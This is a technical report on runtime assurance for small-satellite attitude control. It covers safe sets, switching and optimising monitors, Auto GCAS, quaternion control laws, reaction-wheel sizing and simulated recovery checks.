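# Runtime assurance for autonomous control in small satellites

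## What runtime assurance is and why a satellite would need it

Runtime assurance is an onboard mechanism that monitors a controller during operation and intervenes to keep the system within safe limits. Engineers use it for controllers they could not fully verify beforehand. The method developed in industrial computing and aviation. On small satellites, it mainly applies to the subsystem that controls where the spacecraft points.

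### Small satellites and autonomous control

A small satellite is a spacecraft of at most a few hundred kilograms, and many weigh far less. CubeSats are small satellites built from standard units (U), which are cubes about 10 cm on a side. A 6U CubeSat has six units. *Evaluation of Verification Approaches Applied to a Nonlinear Control System* (Gross, 2016) gives a nominal mass of 1.3 kg or less per unit and traces CubeSats from amateur radio experiments in the 1970s and 1980s through university projects to working missions in the 2010s.

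Every satellite has a payload and a bus. The payload is the camera, receiver or experiment that the mission exists to carry. The bus is everything else, including the structure, power supply, radio, computer and attitude control subsystem. The attitude control subsystem consists of the sensors, software and actuators that measure and change the spacecraft's orientation, or attitude. In the 6U teaching satellite that Gross describes, the bus and chassis weigh about 4 kg, leaving about 8 kg for further subsystems and the payload.

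A satellite in low Earth orbit circles the planet in about an hour and a half. It passes over any one ground station a handful of times a day and stays in view for about ten minutes each time. During these passes, operators collect data and send commands. Between passes, the satellite depends on its own flight software. Much of that software follows a fixed script, but an autonomous controller chooses how to respond to sensor measurements without waiting for an operator. If the controller starts to spin the satellite up just after a pass, operators won't notice before the next one. By then the solar panels may have turned away from the Sun and the battery may be flat.

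### Why testing before launch falls short

A satellite's controller can face too many states to test them all before launch. Three numbers describe the satellite's orientation and three more its rate of rotation. If it carries four reaction wheels (motor-driven flywheels whose acceleration turns the satellite the opposite way), their speeds add another four. A grid of only 100 values for each of these ten numbers has 10²⁰ points. A computer that checked a million points a second would need about three million years, and the grid still leaves out disturbances and broken parts.

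In practice, engineers test a sample of cases. Gross chose 257 test points, spread over the possible starting and final orientations of the 6U satellite, and simulated a manoeuvre for each. The simulations used a PID controller, a classical design that computes its command from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Even with this classical design, the nonlinear equations of motion make it hard to predict which pairs of orientations will break a requirement, so a controller that performs well at two neighbouring points may still fail between them. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost to a software fault that earlier flights had not revealed. It reused software from Ariane 4, and a faulty conversion of a 64-bit number to 16 bits sent it off course until it destroyed itself. Ariane 4 had flown safely with the same code because its trajectories never produced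 so large a number.

Learned controllers are especially hard to verify. Each layer of a neural-network controller multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds the results and applies a nonlinear function. Training sets the weights, often by trial and error in a simulator, so reviewers have no engineer-written rules to inspect. Researchers have proved safety properties for some networks, but Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, judge that the complexity of these systems often rules out rigorous guarantees.

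### The loop

Runtime assurance allows a satellite's controller to remain partly unverified by checking its commands before they reach the actuators. Sensors supply an estimate of the satellite's state, x. The primary controller, which carries out the mission, uses that estimate to compute a desired command, u_des, such as a torque for each wheel. A monitor compares the state and the command with stated limits. A harmless command passes through unchanged. The mechanism replaces a harmful one with either a command from a simpler, already verified backup controller or an altered version of the original. The actuators receive the resulting command, u_act, the satellite moves, and the cycle repeats with a new measurement.

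Hobbs and colleagues give the mechanism two objectives, in order of priority. It must enforce the safety limits, and it must keep u_act as close to u_des as those limits allow. The mechanism treats the primary controller as a black box, so that controller can be a PID controller, a neural network or a human pilot. Other authors call the primary controller the "advanced" or "complex" controller, and the backup the "safety", "recovery" or "reversionary" controller.

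### Within limits and already beyond rescue

Engineers write safety limits as conditions on the state, such as a maximum rotation rate or a minimum angle between a camera and the Sun. The states that satisfy all of these conditions at a given moment make up what Hobbs and colleagues call the constraint set. Being in that set is not enough for safety, because a system can meet every limit now and still be unable to avoid breaking one later. Their example is a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time.

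The same arithmetic applies to a turning satellite. Suppose its camera is 40 degrees from the closest permitted angle to the Sun and is swinging towards it at 1 degree per second, while the wheels can slow the turn by at most 0.01 degrees per second per second. Stopping takes 100 seconds, during which the satellite turns through 1² / (2 × 0.01) = 50 degrees. No controller can prevent it from overshooting the limit by at least 10 degrees, yet even under full braking every reading will stay within limits for the next 55 seconds. At half the speed, the satellite could stop within 12.5 degrees, so the same position would be safe.

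The safe set therefore has to be smaller than the constraint set. It holds only those states in which the satellite respects every limit and can go on respecting it. The mathematical name for this property is forward invariance: once inside the set, the system never leaves. For a set S that lies within the constraint set, the condition is

x(t₀) ∈ S ⇒ x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ t₀

In words, if the state x is in S at some time t₀, it stays in S from then on. In the example, S contains the states in which ω² ≤ 2aθ, where θ is the angle left before the limit, ω is the speed of approach and a is the greatest possible deceleration.

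Whether a set of states is forward invariant depends on both the satellite and its controller. A backup that brakes gently has a smaller safe set than one that uses the full torque of the wheels, and a failed wheel shrinks the set for both. Engineers can't always use the safety limit itself as the boundary of the set. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the states below a cap on total rotation speed do not in general form an invariant set. A tumbling body with three different moments of inertia can speed up with no torque acting on it, as its rotation shifts towards an axis about which it turns more easily. Its rotational energy stays constant as this happens, so a cap on energy does give an invariant set, and a designer can set that cap low enough to keep the satellite within the speed limit.

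### From Simplex to the F-16

Pairing a trusted controller with a more capable one goes back to the Simplex architecture, which the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) was written for factories and similar plants. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) describes the aim as letting engineers change control software safely while the system was running. If the new version misbehaved, the old one took over.

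Lui Sha generalised the scheme in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It divides control between a high-assurance subsystem and a high-performance one. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) summarises the combination as keeping the safety of the first while gaining the features of the second. According to lecture slides on Sha's paper, the high-assurance subsystem relies on well-understood classical controllers and gives up performance for stability and simplicity. The US Air Force then funded a series of programmes on certifying flight-critical software. In one of them, by Gross's account, the firm Barron Associates introduced the "Run Time Assurance" framework in 2011.

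The best-known example in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) of the F-16 fighter. On 5 May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft went into a dive and fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor called "two recover" over the radio three times. At about the third call Auto GCAS took control, rolled the aircraft upright and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The manoeuvre had already begun when the student regained consciousness. He told Thuloweit, in *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, that he woke to the word "recover" and saw the ground coming very fast.

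Gross maps the system onto the parts of runtime assurance. The pilot is the primary controller, and nobody can verify that a pilot won't faint or become distracted. The backup is a single rehearsed manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull. The monitor continuously projects the path the aircraft would follow if this manoeuvre began now, adds a margin, and compares the result with a stored profile of the terrain ahead. When the two touch, the aircraft has reached the edge of its safe set and the system starts the manoeuvre.

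The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make crews switch it off. In a 1995 study of when the system should intervene, pilots dived at the ground and recovered when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided that an intervention would not count as a nuisance if less than 1.5 seconds remained to start a successful recovery. A satellite has no pilot, but an overcautious monitor would needlessly interrupt its observations.

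By August 2016 the Air Force credited Auto GCAS with saving four pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. This is strong evidence for the principle, though Auto GCAS deals with one well-understood hazard, using one backup manoeuvre and an accurate map.

### Four families

Designs differ in how they intervene and how they establish the safe set. A switching design, such as Simplex, transfers control to the backup. An optimising design, or safety filter, searches for the permitted command closest to the primary controller's command, usually using a control barrier function. This function is non-negative in the safe set, and the filter constrains its rate of change so that the system stays there. Either kind of design can use an explicit safe set, which engineers compute before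 flight and store, or an implicit one, which the onboard computer tests by simulating the backup from the current or next state. The examples in the table come from the survey by Hobbs and colleagues.

| | Explicit: safe set computed before operation | Implicit: backup simulated on board |
|---|---|---|
| Switching | Use the backup if the next state would fall outside the stored set. Example: lane keeping in cars | Use the backup if a simulated recovery from the next state would fail. Example: Auto GCAS |
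| Optimising | Find the nearest command that keeps the state in the stored set. Example: the Robotarium, a robot laboratory that runs code from remote users | Find the nearest command that keeps a simulated recovery possible. Example: robot arms |

Using an explicit set takes little computing time on board, but for a system with many state variables the set may be impossible to compute, or so cautious that it rules out much harmless behaviour. Simulation avoids that difficulty and is easier to adapt when the model changes, since engineers need only update the simulator's parameters, but its forecasts become more sensitive to noise the further ahead they reach.

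Designers can also combine the two approaches by computing only a small set of states in which the satellite can remain indefinitely, then having the onboard computer check that the backup can reach it. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a 50 kg spacecraft that must stay at least 0.5 km from another. The small set consists of closed paths around the other craft that need no thrust, and the primary controller keeps command as long as the onboard computer can find a safe route to one of them.

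Switching is easier to build and check, but control may jump rapidly back and forth between the two controllers at the boundary and wear out the actuators. Optimisation acts gradually, but it needs more computation and requires the designer to supply derivatives. The difference in protection can be small. Hobbs and colleagues tested one algorithm from each of the four families on a simulated vehicle whose primary controller accelerated at full power towards an obstacle. All four kept the vehicle within similar regions, though the two optimisation algorithms were slightly more conservative.

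### What remains to be verified

Runtime assurance is promising mainly because it separates safety from performance. If the mechanism guarantees that the safety limits hold whatever the primary controller does, the proof of safety does not get harder as that controller grows more complex, and engineers do not have to repeat it when they change the controller. A satellite team could then upload a retrained network after launch, or try an experimental controller in orbit, without reopening the safety case.

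The monitor, the switching or optimising logic, and the backup must then be verified. Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?" and note that a second mechanism to guard the first would need a third. Designers usually keep these parts simple enough to verify by conventional means. Gross, for example, used the PID controller as the backup and applied formal methods (automated mathematical proof) to the backup and the decision logic. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) shows that even the backup can go without advance proof if the onboard computer checks each recovery path the backup offers. When a new path fails the check, the system can follow the last one that passed. The checker must still be verified.

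The guarantee also applies only to a mathematical model of the satellite, and it no longer holds if the hardware differs enough from that model. Runtime assurance protects the satellite but does not improve the primary controller. If the backup controls the satellite for its entire life, the satellite is safe but may achieve nothing. Hobbs and colleagues therefore insist that designers still need some confidence in the primary controller.

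They also advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller would meet the requirements or where a failure would threaten neither safety nor the mission. Runtime assurance adds cost and requires more testing, and it introduces more parts that can fail and more ways for an attacker to get in. A CubeSat that only has to keep its solar panels pointed at the Sun can probably do without it.

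## How a small satellite controls its orientation

A satellite turns by spinning flywheels inside its body or by using electromagnets that act against the Earth's magnetic field. Its attitude control subsystem runs a loop several times a second. An estimator combines sensor measurements into an estimate of the satellite's attitude and rotation rate. A control law then computes the torque that should bring the satellite closer to its target, and the actuators produce it. Runtime assurance depends on the same estimate as the control law.

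*Guidance Navigation & Control System Architecture for the SOCi CubeSat* (Tormey, 2020) describes the whole control loop for SOC-i, a 2U CubeSat designed at the University of Washington to photograph Seattle. The camera has to point within 7 degrees of its target. The team allotted half of this allowable error to the estimator and half to the controller.

### Sensors and estimation

NASA's *State-of-the-Art of Small Spacecraft Technology* (2026) surveys the parts available for such satellites. The accuracies below come from its chapter on guidance and control, which relies largely on manufacturers' figures.

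| Sensor | What it measures | Typical accuracy | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyroscope | Rotation rate | Many small silicon devices drift by 0.3 to 10 degrees per hour | The error grows until another sensor corrects it |
| Magnetometer | Strength and direction of the magnetic field | Depends on calibration, sometimes repeated in orbit | Wheels, magnetorquers and cables add fields of their own |
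| Sun sensor | Direction of the Sun | 0.1 degrees for good ones, a few degrees for simple photocells | In eclipse, or when the Earth reflects sunlight into it |
| Star tracker | Full attitude, by matching stars to a catalogue | About 8 arcseconds (0.002 degrees) | In glare, or when the satellite turns too fast |

Star trackers are expensive, so SOC-i has a sun sensor and magnetometers instead. Each of these supplies only one direction, which is not enough to determine the satellite's orientation. If only the direction to the Sun is known, the satellite could still have any rotation about the line to the Sun.

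The satellite determines its orientation, called its attitude, from the directions of the Sun and the Earth's magnetic field. Sensors measure both directions relative to the satellite's body, while the flight software computes them relative to the stars from the time, the orbit and a model of the Earth's field. The TRIAD algorithm uses cross products to turn each pair of directions into three perpendicular unit vectors, which form the columns of a matrix. Multiplying the star-referenced matrix by the transpose of the body-referenced one gives the attitude as a rotation between the two frames.

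TRIAD alone cannot meet SOC-i's 3.5-degree limit on estimation error, so its result only serves as the starting point for a Kalman filter. Between measurements the filter advances its estimate with the gyroscope's rates. When a measurement y arrives, the filter corrects the predicted state x̂⁻:

x̂⁺ = x̂⁻ + K(y − Hx̂⁻)

Here Hx̂⁻ is the predicted sensor reading, and the gain K is larger when the sensors are accurate compared with the prediction. The filter also estimates the gyroscope's bias, which is the rotation rate it reports when it is not turning. This matters most in eclipse, when SOC-i must maintain its orientation estimate for up to 35 minutes using only the gyroscope. An uncorrected bias of 10 degrees per hour would add almost 6 degrees of error in that time.

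### Attitude as a quaternion

Three angles, such as roll, pitch and yaw, can describe an attitude, but any description that uses only three numbers fails at some orientations. Zhang, Jin and Su (2022) compare the alternatives in *A perspective on Attitude Control Issues and Techniques*. A rotation matrix works at every orientation but needs nine numbers. Most flight software uses a quaternion, which needs four.

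Any change of orientation amounts to a single turn through some angle φ about some axis a, a vector of length one. The quaternion stores this turn as a vector part and a scalar part:

q_v = a sin(φ/2), q₄ = cos(φ/2)

A 90-degree turn about the z-axis is (0, 0, 0.707, 0.707), and no turn at all is (0, 0, 0, 1). As the satellite rotates at a rate ω, in radians per second about its three body axes, the quaternion changes according to its kinematics:

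dq_v/dt = ½(q₄ω + q_v × ω)

dq₄/dt = −½ q_v · ω

These equations hold at every attitude and contain no sines or cosines, which suits a small processor. But the squares of the quaternion's four numbers must add up to one, and rounding errors in the software slowly move the sum away from one. When Gross ran the 257 simulated manoeuvres without correcting for this, 64 of them appeared to miss the stricter pointing requirement. None did once the program rescaled the quaternion at every step.

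The order of a quaternion's numbers can also cause errors. Tormey puts the scalar first, while Gross and this report put it last. A quaternion in the wrong order still has length one, so checking its length would not reveal the mistake.

### How torque changes the rotation

The kinematics turn a rate into an attitude. Euler's equation turns a torque into a rate:

J dω/dt + ω × Jω = τ

J is the inertia matrix, which describes how hard it is to change the satellite's rotation about each axis, and τ is the torque in newton metres. The first term is the rotational version of mass times acceleration. The second couples the axes. About the first principal axis, for example, the equation becomes

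J₁ dω₁/dt = (J₂ − J₃) ω₂ω₃ + τ₁

*Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) uses inertias of 0.022, 0.044 and 0.056 kg m² for a 6U CubeSat, rounded from Gross's values. If that satellite turns at 3 degrees per second about its second and third axes, the coupling between the axes acts like a torque of 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ N m about the first, even though no actuator is applying one.

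Spinning wheels add to the coupling. If they carry angular momentum h, the second term becomes ω × (Jω + h), the form that Gross and Tormey use. McQuinn and colleagues leave h out. This causes little error while the wheels spin slowly, but a wheel from Gross's testbed carries 0.024 N m s at full speed. Tilting its spin axis at 3 degrees per second takes 1.2 × 10⁻³ N m, many times the torque of an ordinary manoeuvre. A monitor that predicts the satellite's motion without h could then be badly wrong.

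### The control law

To steer, the software first computes the error quaternion δq, the turn that separates the present attitude from the target. A proportional-derivative law then sets the torque:

τ = −k δq_v − d ω

The first term works like a spring, turning the satellite back toward its target about the error axis. The second works like a damper, resisting rotation. With the first term alone, the satellite would repeatedly swing past its target. Gross's PID controller adds an accumulated-error term, which removes small steady offsets.

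An energy argument shows that the law works. Define

V = ½ ω · Jω + 2k(1 − δq₄)

The first part is the energy of rotation and the second is the energy stored in the imaginary spring. V is zero only when the satellite is at rest in its target orientation. Substituting the equations of motion gives dV/dt = −d|ω|². The coupling term drops out because it acts at right angles to ω and so does no work. So V falls whenever the satellite is turning, and the satellite can come to rest only where the spring exerts no torque.

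The proof doesn't depend on the value of J, so the satellite still settles even if engineers have measured its inertia badly. Tormey calls the law "model free". This is useful in a backup controller, although the proof assumes perfect measurements and actuators that can deliver any torque the law requires.

The second assumption fails easily. For a satellite with an inertia of 0.056 kg m², setting k = 1.1 × 10⁻³ N m and d = 1.1 × 10⁻² N m s brings it close to its target in about a minute without overshoot. For a 90-degree error, the law initially commands a torque of 7.8 × 10⁻⁴ N m, then much less as the satellite starts to turn. SOC-i therefore has a second controller that limits the turning rate. It speeds the satellite up, lets it coast, then slows it down, and behaves like the ordinary law once the error is small. Tormey notes that clipping the torque alone would not be enough, because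 it can invalidate the proof of stability.

### The long way round

Every attitude has two quaternions, one the negative of the other, because a turn of 270 degrees one way ends in the same place as a turn of 90 degrees the other way. The control law above drives δq₄ towards +1, so if δq₄ starts out negative, the satellite turns through more than 180 degrees even though a shorter turn would reach the same attitude. *Sliding Mode Attitude Maneuver Control for Rigid Spacecraft without Unwinding* (2020) calls this unwinding.

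At δq₄ = −1, the satellite is exactly on target, but the energy function V is 4k, its largest value for a satellite at rest. This is an unstable equilibrium, so the slightest disturbance sends the satellite through a full turn back to where it started. *Sliding Motions on SO(3), Sliding Subgroups* (2019) shows a quaternion controller doing this. The wrong sign can appear without an unusual fault. For instance, following the kinematics through one complete revolution changes q into −q.

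The usual cure is to multiply the spring term by the sign of the scalar part:

τ = −k sgn(δq₄) δq_v − d ω

where sgn(0) counts as +1. The torque now always pulls the short way, an approach that *Sliding on Manifolds* (2020) also takes. A difficulty remains near 180 degrees, where the two directions are about equally long. Sensor noise can flip the sign of δq₄ at every step, so that the controller pushes first one way and then the other and the satellite gets nowhere. Mayhew, Sanfelice and Teel, in *Robust Global Asymptotic Attitude Stabilization of a Rigid Body*, state that no quaternion feedback without memory can both work from every attitude and withstand such noise.

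Their remedy is to store the chosen direction as a variable equal to +1 or −1 and flip it only once δq₄ has passed zero by a set margin. With a margin of 0.1, the satellite sometimes turns through 191 degrees when 169 would have been enough, but noise must shift the estimate by about 23 degrees to reverse a decision and then reverse it back. Mayhew and colleagues extend the method to moving targets and to gyroscopes with a constant bias in *Quaternion-Based Hybrid Control for Robust Global Attitude Tracking*.

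A monitor must also handle signs correctly, so it should compute the pointing error as 2 arccos |δq₄|. Without the absolute value, a satellite exactly on target could show an error of 360 degrees, and the monitor would switch to the backup unnecessarily.

### Wheels that fill up

A reaction wheel of inertia D spinning at ψ radians per second holds angular momentum Dψ. Without outside torques, the total angular momentum of the body and wheels stays constant. If a motor speeds the wheel up in one direction, the body turns in the other. Returning the wheel to its original speed stops the body, so a turn that starts and ends at rest leaves the wheel's momentum unchanged.

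Outside torques add momentum that builds up in the satellite's wheels. In Tormey's simulation of SOC-i, the main torques are 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ N m from the satellite's own magnetism, 6 × 10⁻⁸ from the thin upper atmosphere, 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ from uneven gravity and 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ from sunlight. If they all acted in the same direction, they would add about 2.8 × 10⁻³ N m s in a 90-minute orbit. SOC-i's wheels must be able to absorb at least 0.01 N m s, and at that minimum they would fill in three or four orbits. In practice, some of the torque cancels out and they fill more slowly. A wheel that has reached its top speed is saturated, which means it can slow down but cannot absorb more momentum in the same direction.

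Removing the momentum stored in the wheels requires an external torque, which magnetorquers supply on most small satellites in Earth orbit. Current in a magnetorquer's coil creates a magnetic dipole m, and the Earth's field B exerts a torque τ = m × B on it. The software chooses a dipole whose torque opposes the stored momentum. The wheels then slow down to counter this torque and keep the satellite from turning.

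Magnetorquers unload wheels slowly. Each coil in the Air Force Institute of Technology (AFIT) testbed that Gross describes has 400 turns of copper wire around an area of 0.0036 m² and carries half an ampere, which gives a magnetic moment of 0.72 A m². In a typical low-orbit field of 3 × 10⁻⁵ tesla, the coil produces at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ N m. At that torque, unloading one full AFIT wheel takes at least 18 minutes. It usually takes longer because a magnetorquer produces no torque along the field line, so it can't remove momentum in that direction until the satellite reaches a part of its orbit where the field points differently.

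### Three wheels or four

Three wheels, one along each body axis, are the minimum for full control. If one fails, the satellite loses wheel control about that axis. According to NASA, wheels fail often enough that many missions carry a second set of three. Smaller satellites do not have room for a second set, so designers often install four tilted wheels instead.

AFIT's 6U testbed has four wheels arranged in a pyramid, with their spin axes tilted 45 degrees from the z-axis and spaced evenly around it. Each wheel contributes only part of its momentum to any one axis, but together the four can hold 2.8 times the momentum of a single wheel about the z-axis and twice that of a single wheel about x or y. If one fails, the other three can still produce torque in every direction. The momentum capacity about each axis falls by half, but it is still at least as much as that of three working wheels,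 one aligned with each axis.

A fourth wheel complicates the software, which must divide the three-axis torque from the control law among four wheels. Gross does this with the pseudoinverse, a matrix that gives the wheel commands with the smallest sum of squares. SOC-i, which also has four wheels, uses a method that minimizes the largest individual wheel command.

If two opposite wheels in the pyramid spin one way and the other two spin equally fast the other way, their momenta cancel and the satellite is unaffected. Designers can use this to keep wheels away from zero speed, where most perform poorly. But all four wheels could also be close to their limits while their total momentum is zero, so a monitor has to check every wheel.

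Gross's testbed is a classroom unit. Its wheels would not survive launch vibration, and its electronics could command only three of them at a time. The wheels' inertia was also uncertain. The computer drawing gave 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ kg m² because someone had selected the wrong material, and an instrument measured 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ kg m². When the testbed spun its wheels on an air bearing, it turned about twice as fast as predicted, which implied 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ kg m². Gross used the instrument's value in the simulations, though the instrument was meant for much larger objects.

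### Sizing a wheel

Suppose a 6U satellite must turn 90 degrees in 60 seconds about the axis with its largest moment of inertia, 0.056 kg m². Its rotation speeds up for the first 30 seconds and slows down for the last 30.

- The angle θ is 1.57 radians, so the acceleration is 4θ/T² = 4 × 1.57/60² = 1.75 × 10⁻³ rad/s².
- The torque is 0.056 × 1.75 × 10⁻³ = 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ N m.
- The rate peaks after 30 seconds at 0.052 rad/s, or 3 degrees per second.
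- The body then holds 0.056 × 0.052 = 2.9 × 10⁻³ N m s, which has to come from the wheel.
- A wheel of inertia 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ kg m² on the same axis must change speed by 71 rad/s, or about 680 rpm.

AFIT's wheels reach about 5,500 rpm, so a wheel that starts at rest uses an eighth of its speed range for the turn. The motor can deliver more than 70 times the torque the turn needs. Gross calculated that the full array could spin the satellite at 68.7 degrees per second about this axis. The requirement was 3 degrees per second and the goal was 7, so he concluded that the wheels were probably over-designed.

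### Design choices that create hazards

The margin disappears if the wheels already carry momentum. A wheel that idles at 5,000 rpm can speed up by only 500 rpm in that direction, so the same turn would peak at about 2.2 degrees per second and take longer.

Turning the satellite can also overload a wheel, because stored momentum keeps its direction relative to the stars while the satellite turns around it. Suppose three wheels are aligned with the satellite's x, y and z axes, and the x and y wheels are each at 90 percent of capacity. After a 45-degree turn about z, all of the momentum from those two wheels lies along one wheel's axis, and that wheel would have to hold 127 percent of its capacity. It can't, so the satellite keeps some of the momentum as unwanted rotation. A monitor that checks only current wheel speeds will miss this problem.

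Powerful wheels also make a faulty controller more dangerous. At the maximum acceleration in Gross's model, AFIT's wheels go from rest to full speed in just over three seconds, so a fault could have the satellite spinning at nearly 70 degrees per second before anyone noticed. Smaller wheels would limit the damage, but they would saturate sooner.

Magnetorquers are too weak to make a quick backup. In the example above, the wheels stop a rotation of 3 degrees per second in 30 seconds, while the satellite turns 45 degrees. One AFIT coil takes over two minutes to stop the same rotation, even in the best possible magnetic field, and the satellite turns about 200 degrees in that time. A runtime assurance system that relies on magnetorquers therefore has to intervene far earlier than one that uses wheels.

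Sensors can fail just when the monitor needs them. Cheaper star trackers lose the stars when the satellite turns faster than about 0.3 degrees per second, though expensive ones may work at up to 3 degrees per second. During the 60-second turn, a cheaper tracker would lose the stars for 54 seconds, and the orientation estimate would have to come from the gyroscope. Turning slowly enough to keep the stars in view throughout would take more than five minutes. Coarse sun sensors don't have this problem, but their estimates can be off by several degrees, so the monitor has to keep the satellite at least that much further from every limit.

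Many small satellites have panels and antennas fixed to the body. The 6U satellite that McQuinn and colleagues model has its solar panel, antenna and inspection sensor on three faces at right angles to each other, and it consumes a constant 15 W. With their efficiency figures, a 300 cm² panel would produce about 23 W when facing the Sun directly, and less than 15 W once the satellite turned more than 49 degrees away. If the satellite passes over its ground station with the Sun directly overhead, pointing the antenna straight down puts the panel edge-on to the Sun, where it produces no power. A controller rewarded only for good communication could hold that attitude until the battery ran down, even with every wheel well within its limits.

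## Switching to a simpler backup controller

In a switching design, a backup controller takes over as soon as the primary controller issues an unsafe command, and it controls the satellite until conditions allow the primary to resume. The switch must happen while the backup can still save the satellite, which may be long before any reading looks alarming.

### How control changes hands

The decision module, a monitor combined with a software switch, sits between the two controllers and the wheels. At every control step, it reads the satellite's estimated state (attitude, rotation rates and wheel speeds) and the command each controller has just computed from that state. Both controllers run all the time, so the backup's command is ready in the same step the satellite needs it.

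The module predicts where the primary controller's command would take the satellite and tests the result:

u_act = u_des if the predicted state lies in the safe set

u_act = u_b otherwise

Here u_b is the backup's command. In this basic form, the module passes on one command or the other and never blends them, which keeps the logic short enough for a reviewer to check line by line.

A PID backup needs some care at the handover because part of its command depends on accumulated error. While the primary controller steers, the backup accumulates errors it cannot correct, so it may command a large, unnecessary torque when it takes over. Designers can prevent this by holding the accumulated error at zero until the handover.

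### When to give control back

The simplest rule returns control to the primary controller as soon as the test passes again. Hobbs and colleagues call this an unlatched design. It works poorly when the primary controller keeps pushing the satellite towards the same limit. The backup pulls the satellite just inside the limit and the test passes, but then the primary controller pushes it outwards again and the test fails. With ten control steps a second, the wheel torque could reverse at every step.

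Besides wearing out the motors, such chatter may interrupt other equipment on board. It also keeps the satellite at the edge of its safe set, where it does no useful work and has the least room for error. Switching between two controllers in certain patterns can also make the satellite's oscillations grow, even if each controller would settle the satellite on its own.

The remedy is to make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking over. The backup might take over when the satellite can only just stop before a limit, but keep control until the satellite has 20 degrees to spare and is turning at less than half a degree per second. A latched design keeps the backup in control until a separate release condition is met, such as a fixed time, a particular attitude or an operator's approval. Auto GCAS releases control of the F-16 once the aircraft's path is clear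 of the ground. Requiring an operator's approval is the most cautious choice for a satellite, but with only a handful of passes a day, the satellite can lose hours of observation each time.

### Why the limit itself is too late

Consider a satellite with a moment of inertia of 0.0428 kg m² whose wheels can apply 0.6 mN m. Its greatest deceleration is

a = 0.0006 / 0.0428 = 0.0140 rad/s², or 0.803 degrees per second per second.

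If it is turning at 10 degrees per second, it needs about 12.5 seconds to stop. In that time it turns through

ω² / 2a = 10² / (2 × 0.803) = 62 degrees.

A monitor that waits until the camera reaches its forbidden angle to the Sun would therefore let it swing 62 degrees past. Any delay makes this worse. The estimator needs time to notice the motion, the computer to run the test, and the motors to respond. If these delays add up to T = 1 second and the satellite coasts in the meantime, it covers another 10 degrees and needs 72 in all. The primary controller may keep control only while the remaining angle θ satisfies

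θ > ωT + ω² / 2a

This still assumes that the primary controller does nothing harmful during the delay. A faulty one may go on accelerating towards the limit at full torque, and the requirement then becomes

θ > 2ωT + aT² + ω² / 2a

| Turning rate | Angle to stop, no delay | With a 1-second delay | With 1 second of full torque the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 degree/s | 0.6° | 1.6° | 3.4° |
| 3 degrees/s | 5.6° | 8.6° | 12.4° |
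| 5 degrees/s | 15.6° | 20.6° | 26.4° |
| 10 degrees/s | 62° | 72° | 83° |

At low rotation rates, the delay accounts for most of the stopping distance, so faster software helps more than stronger reaction wheels. At 10 degrees per second, braking accounts for most of it, and the best remedy is to forbid such rates near a limit.

The calculation also assumes that the wheels can absorb the satellite's angular momentum. Stopping this satellite from 10 degrees per second transfers 7.5 × 10⁻³ N m s to them, which is more than a nearly saturated wheel can take. The decision module therefore has to check wheel speeds too.

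### Storing the boundary

The inequality for θ defines an explicit safe set, and the satellite can check whether it is inside that set with a few multiplications. The inequality is exact only for rotation about one fixed axis. For rotation about all three axes, engineers usually look for a quantity that never rises while the backup is in control, and use one of its values as the boundary of the safe set.

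The energy function V from the previous section is such a quantity. Suppose the satellite above has the same inertia about every axis, and its backup is the proportional-derivative law with k = 4 × 10⁻⁴ N m and d = 4 × 10⁻³ N m s. Its target attitude keeps the camera 60 degrees from the forbidden region. At rest 60 degrees off target, the satellite would have

V = 2k(1 − cos 30°) = 1.07 × 10⁻⁴ joules.

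A satellite that starts with less energy than this can therefore never get 60 degrees off target, and the states below this energy form an invariant set. Inside that set, the control law never commands more than 0.48 mN m of torque, which the wheels can deliver, so the proof holds despite the torque limit.

The stored set is conservative. It limits a satellite passing through its target attitude to 4.1 degrees per second, although full braking could stop the satellite within 60 degrees from 9.8 degrees per second. A monitor using this set would often interrupt a primary controller that was doing nothing dangerous.

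### Simulating the recovery

Abate, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions*, recover much of this lost freedom with an implicit method. They store only a small invariant set, called the backup set, and at each control step the onboard computer checks the way back to it:

1. It takes the present state and predicts where the primary controller's command would lead over a short period.
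2. From there it simulates the backup controller for a longer period.
3. It checks that the satellite respects the limit at every point along the way and ends inside the backup set.
4. If so, it passes on the primary controller's command. If not, it applies the backup's.

The simulation has to end with the satellite in the backup set, because a satellite that has avoided the limit for 15 seconds might still reach it in the next second.

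Unknown disturbances would make a single simulated path unreliable, so Abate and colleagues compute a box that is certain to contain every state the satellite could reach under any disturbance up to a stated size. They track two opposite corners of the box through time, which takes one simulation with twice the usual number of variables. The satellite passes the test only if the box stays within the limit throughout and fits inside the backup set at the end.

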